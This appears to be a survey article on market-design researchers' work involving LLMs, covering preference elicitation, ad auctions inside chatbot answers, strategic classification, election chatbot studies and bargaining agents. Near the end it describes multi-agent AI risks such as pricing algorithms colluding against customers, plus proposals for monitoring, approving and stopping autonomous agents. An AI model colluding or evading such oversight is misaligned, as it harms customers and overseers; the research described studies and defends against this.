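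Seuken has also used language models to reduce the number of questions people have to answer. Some business schools, including Wharton and Columbia, assign courses with a system that asks students to score courses and say which go well or badly together. Students often make mistakes when they do this. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, including Seuken and Parkes, 2025) describes a system in which each student writes a paragraph about what she wants. An LLM uses the paragraph to answer questions on her behalf, such as which of two timetables she would prefer, and the answers train a model of her preferences.

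The LLM makes mistakes too, so the researchers used a training method that tolerates them. The student's true values still give the best fit if the LLM answers correctly more than half the time, and every LLM they tested was right at least 71% of the time. Using the paragraph increased the value of students' timetables by 19.3% over the original reports. An earlier system, in which students answered 20 such questions themselves, increased it by 14.2%.

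The students were simulated, however. Another LLM wrote each student's paragraph from a list of their exact preferences, which a real student may not be able to describe so completely. Every course also had unlimited places, so students did not have to compete for them. The test supports the idea that an LLM can turn a good description into useful answers, but it does not show whether real students write good descriptions.

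Seuken's work on market design has also produced rules for drone traffic and for matching children in foster care with adoptive families, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

### Auctions for space in AI answers

Search engines sell advertising in fixed slots, but a chatbot's answer has no such slots. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed an auction for each token, the word or piece of a word that an LLM writes at each step. Every advertiser has its own LLM and bids to influence the next token. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out a problem with this auction. An airline might pay for most of a sentence recommending cheap flights to Hawaii and then lose the auction for the word that names the airline.

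At Google, Feng and his colleagues kept the advertising auction separate from the LLM that writes the text. *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an auction module gives each advertisement a number for its prominence, and an LLM writes a summary that should give each one attention in proportion to that number. A third module predicts how often users will click on an advertisement of a given prominence. Advertisers have no reason to misstate their values if higher bids never reduce prominence, greater prominence never reduces clicks, and the predictions are right on average.

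The payment rule extends the second-price auction. Suppose a bid of $1 per click gets an advertiser a 2% chance of a click, and a bid of $3 raises that to 5%. An advertiser who bids $4 pays $1 × 0.02 + $3 × 0.03, or 11 cents, each time her advertisement appears. She pays for each part of her click rate at the lowest bid that would have won it, so if she bids more than a click is worth to her, any extra clicks she gains cost more than they are worth.

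The weak point is the LLM, which has to write text that turns a number into the right amount of human attention. The experiments controlled the number of words each advertisement received and used artificial queries and advertisements, so how real readers would respond is still unknown.

*Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) instead inserts complete advertisements at chosen points in the text. Feng is again a co-author, and the paper appeared at the ACM Web Conference in 2026. In ordinary search advertising, every advertiser prefers the top slot. But in an AI-generated answer about pets, a dog food brand may do best after a sentence on diet and a vet after one on check-ups, so the auction has to decide both which advertisements to show and where to put each one.

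Advertisements also take clicks from each other. Suppose two ads would each get a click 20% of the time if shown alone. If users look at both and choose, each gets about 16.7%. If users read from the top and leave after the first click, the first ad gets 20% and the second 16%. The researchers can compute the best auction efficiently when users look at every ad. When users read in order, they have an algorithm that gets within roughly a factor of four of the best result, but a higher bid might reduce an advertiser's clicks, which would give her a reason to bid dishonestly. The version that avoids this problem has a weaker guarantee, which gets worse as the number of ad positions grows.

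Seuken's approach to advertising lets advertisers influence the whole answer. In Soumalias, Curry and Seuken's auction, MOSAIC, each advertiser reports how much it values any possible reply. The ideal probability of a reply is then proportional to

(its probability under the original LLM) × e^(total value to advertisers / τ),

where a larger τ keeps the answers closer to the original. Suppose a user asks how to learn an instrument, and the LLM would give a plain answer twice as often as one that mentions a certain music school. If the mention is worth 1.5 to advertisers in total and τ is 1, the chance of the plain answer falls from 67% to 31%.

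This is the standard formula for RLHF, with advertisers' values in place of the reward learned from human comparisons. Comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel, whereas MOSAIC collects values from advertisers directly and sets payments that make honesty their best policy on average. In practice, it generates several candidate replies and picks one with adjusted probabilities, so the platform doesn't need access to the LLM's weights. The payments work even with few candidates, but an advertiser can still lose money on a particular reply. MOSAIC also measures usefulness to the user only by closeness to the original LLM, so a reply could stay close and still recommend a worse music school.

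According to Google Research's page *Zhe Feng*, much of Feng's other recent work is about software that bids on advertisers' behalf within a budget or towards a required return.

### When AI competes with the people it learns from

*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024), which Feng co-authored, models competition between a human creator and generative AI. In each round, the human picks a topic or takes a break, the AI publishes on the topic it is currently best at, and a user chooses between them. The AI produces content more cheaply, but it improves on a topic only when the human publishes about it.

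How long that improvement lasts depends on the topic. If news loses half its training value each round, three articles in a row leave the AI with the equivalent of 0.875 of a fresh article, and two rounds without new articles reduce this to about 0.22. History articles keep their full value. In the model, a human who writes about history therefore eventually stops, because the AI becomes too good for new work to pay. The researchers give an efficient method for earning as much as possible before then.

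For news, finding the best plan is computationally intractable under a standard assumption, but a simple plan achieves close to half the best possible return. Under that plan, the creator publishes whatever brings the highest return over a short period, then stops for a while so that the AI's knowledge goes out of date. Any plan without such breaks can do extremely badly.

The breaks work because the model treats all human creators as one person. A single journalist who stopped writing would lose income while the AI kept learning from everyone else, so real creators would have to stop together, and the model does not show how they could organise that. It also assumes that AI never improves by learning from AI-generated content. If that assumption is false, the strategy would be even weaker.

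## How do alumni study people and AI agents acting together?

Chara Podimata studies what happens when the people in a machine learning system's data change their behavior. Developers of these systems often assume that people will go on behaving as before, whereas auction designers assume that bidders will respond to the rules. According to MIT Sloan's page *Chara Podimata*, she came to MIT after a postdoc at Berkeley and is now an assistant professor of operations research and statistics.

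### Applicants who respond to a loan rule

Suppose a bank notices that people with four or more credit cards usually repay their loans, while people with three or fewer usually don't. It announces that it will lend to anyone with at least four. A loan is worth $500 to each applicant, and opening a card costs $200 in fees and trouble. Someone with three cards will open a fourth, and someone with two will open two more, though neither has become more likely to repay. This is the problem of strategic classification, which is machine learning in which people change their behaviour in response to the rule used to judge them.

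The bank can plan for this. Nobody will open three new cards, because that would cost $600. If the bank requires six cards, everyone who started with four or more can still qualify, and nobody who started with three or fewer will try. The rule is accurate again, but a good borrower who started with four cards now spends $400 on two she doesn't need. If opening a card costs her $300 instead, because she has less free time, she will give up and the bank will lose a good customer.

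*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews research on how to keep such rules accurate, whom they harm, and how they can encourage real improvement. Paying off old debts might make someone a better borrower, while getting an extra credit card does not, so a bank may want applicants to respond to a rule that rewards paying off debts. To design such a rule, the bank has to know which features cause people to repay. Most of this research assumes that applicants know the exact rule, which Podimata considers far from the truth. Researchers have not settled on a standard way to model people who know only part of it.

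### Learning when the data respond

The bank in the example knew everyone's costs, but a company that runs a spam filter has to learn from the messages it receives, which senders write with the current filter in mind. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) shows how badly this can mislead the company.

In their example, the company chooses between two filters, A and B. Senders can alter a message slightly, and they do if that gets it past the filter. The table shows how often each filter would be wrong.

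| Messages that senders wrote to get past | Errors by filter A | Errors by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 20% | 5% |
| Filter B | 90% | 25% |

A company that uses A makes about 200 errors on 1,000 messages. B makes only 50 errors when tested on the same messages, but it makes 250 once the company switches and senders adapt to it. Going back to A then looks much worse, because A would get 90% of the new messages wrong. Most of those are legitimate messages that need a small change to get past A, which their senders don't bother to make while B is in use.

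The usual measure of a learning method is external regret, the number of errors it made minus the number the best single filter would have made on the same messages. Stackelberg regret instead compares the method with the single filter that makes the fewest errors once senders have adapted to it. In this example, a company that nearly always uses A has a Stackelberg regret close to zero, but its external regret grows by 150 for every 1,000 messages. If it nearly always uses B, its external regret is close to zero, but its Stackelberg regret grows by 50 for every 1,000 messages. Chen and colleagues prove that whatever filters the company chooses here, at least one kind of regret must grow in proportion to the number of messages. Standard methods aim for low external regret, so they can settle on the worse filter while appearing to do well.

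Their own algorithm, Grinder, aims for low Stackelberg regret. It relies on a limit, δ, on how far a sender can move a message's measured features. If the company sees an altered message, the original must lie within δ of it, and anything else the sender could have sent must lie within 2δ. Any filter that treats that whole area the same way would have given a known verdict, so Grinder can score many filters that the company never used. It divides the possible filters into smaller and smaller regions as it learns. After T messages, its regret is at most of the order of

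√(T × log(T × R) × log R),

where R is the size of the whole set of filters divided by the size of the smallest region. If R stays about the same, 100 times as many messages reduce the average regret per message roughly tenfold.

Grinder needs feedback afterwards on whether each message was spam. An email company might get this from users' complaints, but a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. This makes the algorithm less widely useful than the theorem about regret, which shows the risk of testing a new rule on data that people produced under an old one.

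### Chatbots during the 2024 election

Podimata's research on elections examines how AI models respond to people. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2025), Podimata and six co-authors questioned 12 LLM set-ups almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 versions. Some versions began with a statement such as "I am a Republican", and others asked for a short answer or an explanation.

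The researchers tested models released before July 2024. They ran three of them, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both with and without web search. The project cost them about $33,500, on top of free credits from OpenAI and Google.

The models' answers sometimes changed abruptly. GPT-4o's answers changed on 2 October, when OpenAI updated the model. Answers from several Claude and GPT models changed together on 3 September, and the researchers could not explain why. Most of the changes were small. On 24 September, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how different income groups would vote. The next day it declined again but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic. The researchers scored how much an answer's overall meaning changed, but the score doesn't show whether a change favoured a candidate.

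Every model's answers also changed with what users said about themselves. Gemini 1.0 Pro's changed the most, while GPT-4o's changed mainly with the user's party. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of the healthcare debate for a Democrat and a Republican had similar content but differed in order and emphasis. Only the Republican's version included lowering costs among the party's priorities.

When the researchers asked which candidate various adjectives best described, the models tended to link Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt" and Kamala Harris with "compassionate". For every adjective, more than 40% of responses were non-answers.

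Many models would not predict a winner, so the researchers calculated the result implied by their other answers. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of Trump voters, 30% of Harris voters and 50% of all voters will call crime important. Those figures are consistent only if Trump gets 40% of the vote, because 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. GPT-4o does not seem to have had a hidden forecast, since its implied winner depended on the question. Questions about policy issues tended to point to Harris, while questions about the candidates or how well the government was working tended to point to Trump. Some answers were inconsistent with any result. For example, GPT-4o predicted that voters as a whole would be less optimistic about the next generation's lives than each candidate's supporters.

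The study queried the models through developer interfaces, not the chatbots that most voters use. It cut answers off after about 100 words, so some models with web search hit the limit before they had answered. The researchers did not test whether the answers influenced anyone's vote.

In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared some of the same answers with real polls. The models had predicted what share of voters would tell exit pollsters they had a favourable opinion of each candidate. The researchers checked nine set-ups against five polls from July to October 2024.

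The polls showed opinion of Harris almost evenly split. On average over the period, all nine set-ups overestimated her popularity. The middle prediction was about 60% favourable, 10 to 15 points above the average poll, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted more than 80%. Errors about Trump were smaller. The models put his popularity 5 to 8 points below Gallup and Quinnipiac, but above the other three polls. Web search did not reliably improve the predictions.

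The comparison isn't perfect, because three of the polls surveyed all adults, while the models were predicting the views of people who voted. That could explain a few points of error, but hardly 30 or more. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained far more about Trump, who had been in national politics for a decade, than about Harris as a candidate. They also point out that a model can be wrong about public opinion without being biased towards a candidate. The questions were simple and the models are now old, so the results don't rule out that a system built for the purpose could do better, but they are a good reason not to use a chatbot's estimate in place of a poll.

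### Zhang's designs for groups of people

Haoqi Zhang's Harvard thesis was about computational environment design, which means changing a setting so that the people in it act as the designer hopes. Unlike an auctioneer, the owner of a website often can't ask people what they want or set all the rules, but can change the rewards or the layout and watch what people do.

Suppose the designer of a help forum wants members to answer more questions and can offer them points. A member ignores an offer of 3 points per answer but accepts 6. The designer now knows that the least she will accept is between 3 and 6 points, and can try 4 or 5 next. Each new offer influences her behaviour and reveals something about her preferences. Microsoft gave Parkes $15,000 for work on this idea in 2009, while Zhang was his student.

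Zhang also worked on jobs that are hard to divide among a crowd because the parts depend on one another. In a travel plan, for example, one person's choice of restaurant affects how much time and money are left for everyone else's suggestions. Mobi, a system he and his colleagues presented in 2012, let a crowd work on a shared itinerary. The software checked the plan against the traveller's requirements and listed what still needed attention, so people could choose a useful task without a manager.

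Zhang is now an associate professor of computer science and design at Northwestern, where he directs a programme called Design, Technology, and Research and co-directs the Delta Lab. He studies what he calls "computational ecosystems", combinations of people and software that solve problems together. Much of his recent work is about teaching. In 2026, he and Leesha Maliakal Shah published Compass, a system that helps students plan their work in design studios. He also co-wrote a paper that year on how programmers can become experts by studying professional code now that AI is widely used.

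AI is part of the background to that second paper, but none of this work is clearly about AI agents. Zhang's older question of how to influence participants whose preferences one can't see would apply to software agents too, though he has mostly studied it with people.

### Agents that imagine their opponent

Zhe Feng has moved closer to multi-agent AI, the study of how AI systems interact with each other or with people. He co-wrote *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on bargaining. In one of its games, a seller has an item that cost 43 to make, and a buyer can spend up to 63. Neither knows the other's figure. They exchange up to ten messages, and any deal splits the gain of 20 between them.

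The same two agents play repeatedly, so each has a chance to learn how the other bargains. LLMs were poor at this. When two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 rounds with a full record of the earlier rounds, they usually did about as well in the last five as in the first five. Telling an agent to be cunning, desperate or fair did not solve the problem, because the best style depended on the opponent.

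The researchers' solution adapts fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which a player assumes that the opponent will keep behaving as it has on average so far. Before each message, their agent does the following:

1. A second LLM reads the record of past rounds, summarises the opponent's habits and prepares to play its part.
2. The agent thinks of five different strategies and drafts a message for each.
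3. For each draft, the agent and the imitation opponent play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the draft that led to the best result.

When the imitation opponent can't reliably predict what the real one would do, its instructions are to lean towards replies that favour the agent. This encourages the agent to try approaches whose results are still uncertain.

The second game has more room for cooperation. One player holds 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other holds the reverse. Each values its plentiful good at 0.5 per unit and its scarce good at 2.5, so each starts with goods worth 25. If they swap all 25 units of their plentiful goods, both end up with goods worth 75.

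Liu and colleagues compared their method with four others, using Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two roles in each game. Their method had the best average result in 11 of the 12 cases, though some of the leads were tiny. With Claude as the seller, it beat the next best method by 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 2. Turning on a model's built-in thinking mode was much less reliable and made the results worse in four of the eight cases where the researchers could test it. In the trading game, the two players' combined gains were highest when both used the new method. This result matters more than winning the first game, because there a better price for one side is a worse price for the other.

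Chen and Podimata's spam filters help explain a gap in the theory behind the method. In simple games with a fixed list of moves, fictitious play with some added randomness guarantees low external regret, which means a player does almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have done against the moves the opponent actually made. But a seller may make different offers to a stubborn buyer, and external regret doesn't account for this. A buyer could therefore have low regret and still have missed a better deal that a different approach would have produced.

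*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), by researchers outside the group, studies how LLMs with private information bargain over supply contracts. In theory, fully rational agents would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both sides. More capable models realised more of the possible gains and were less likely to accept contracts that left them worse off than no deal. So some of the difficulty Feng and his co-authors found may shrink as models improve, even without a special method.

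### When people can use the agents

Kehang Zhu, advised by Parkes and MIT's John Horton, wrote his 2026 dissertation on LLMs in strategic environments. He studies AI agents as stand-ins for human decision-makers and runs experiments to find out when they behave like people. Feng's bargaining experiments, by contrast, involve no human participants.

In February 2026, Zhu and his colleagues published an experiment in which people negotiated in groups with help from AI. The AI could act as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that bargained on the user's behalf. According to ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research for investors and founders, 243 people took part. The delegate helped the group by proposing trades that made some people better off and nobody worse off. The underlying agents could bargain better than humans, but the groups gained less than that ability would suggest because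 of how people saw the AI, how the interface worked and whether they chose to use it. Testing two AI agents against each other can therefore overstate how much they would help people who are free to ignore them.

### What can go wrong among many agents

Parkes has worked on the risks of such systems since at least 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, gave him $200,000 for a project called "Mechanism Design for Multiple AIs". The Cooperative AI Foundation also gave him $140,000 for work on robust cooperation between 2023 and 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which he wrote with Nisarg Shah, a former postdoc in the group, and many others, divides the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

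Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but fail to reach it. Two self-driving cars may both be designed to avoid a crash but follow different conventions about which one gives way. Conflict happens when agents have different goals and reach a result that is bad for all of them, such as a failed negotiation that could have benefited both sides. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. Making agents better at cooperating may therefore reduce the first two risks but increase the third.

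*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also lists seven factors that can cause or worsen these failures. Some are familiar from economics, including private information and the difficulty of making believable promises. Others come from putting many agents together. Errors can spread through a network, competition can favour harmful behaviour, and a group may develop abilities or goals that no single member has. The remaining two are unstable feedback between agents and new kinds of security weakness. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but it does not show how likely each failure is.

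### Alumni at AI companies and safety organisations

Before he joined the Partnership on AI, Eric Mibuari was a doctoral student working on collusion, in which sellers' pricing algorithms keep prices high together. Online shops usually give one seller the most prominent place on a product's page. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), Mibuari, Parkes and two colleagues trained a shop's software to choose that seller in a way that discouraged collusion. They tested it in simulations where the sellers' algorithms learned from their profits.

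Matthias Gerstgrasser, whom the Harvard EconCS Group lists as a postdoc, later went to OpenAI. At Harvard, he and Parkes worked on training an AI agent to commit to a strategy that other agents will learn to respond to. The bank in the loan example faces the same kind of problem, with applicants in place of the other agents.

Yonadav Shavit, who finished his doctorate in 2023 under Ariel Procaccia and Yannai Gonczarowski, also began by studying people who respond to algorithms. Podimata cites his 2020 work on rules that lead people to make real improvements. He then turned to checking whether AI developers keep to agreed limits on training. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that specialised chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check the snapshots against the developer's records by repeating parts of the training.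 The proposal depends on inspectors knowing where large numbers of chips are, since they can't check hidden ones.

At OpenAI, Shavit was lead author on *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an early set of recommendations for AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. The paper recommends that people approve an agent's most consequential actions, that other software monitor the agent, and that someone always be able to stop it. It also discusses how to trace an agent's actions to a responsible person, which matters most when the agent deals with strangers.
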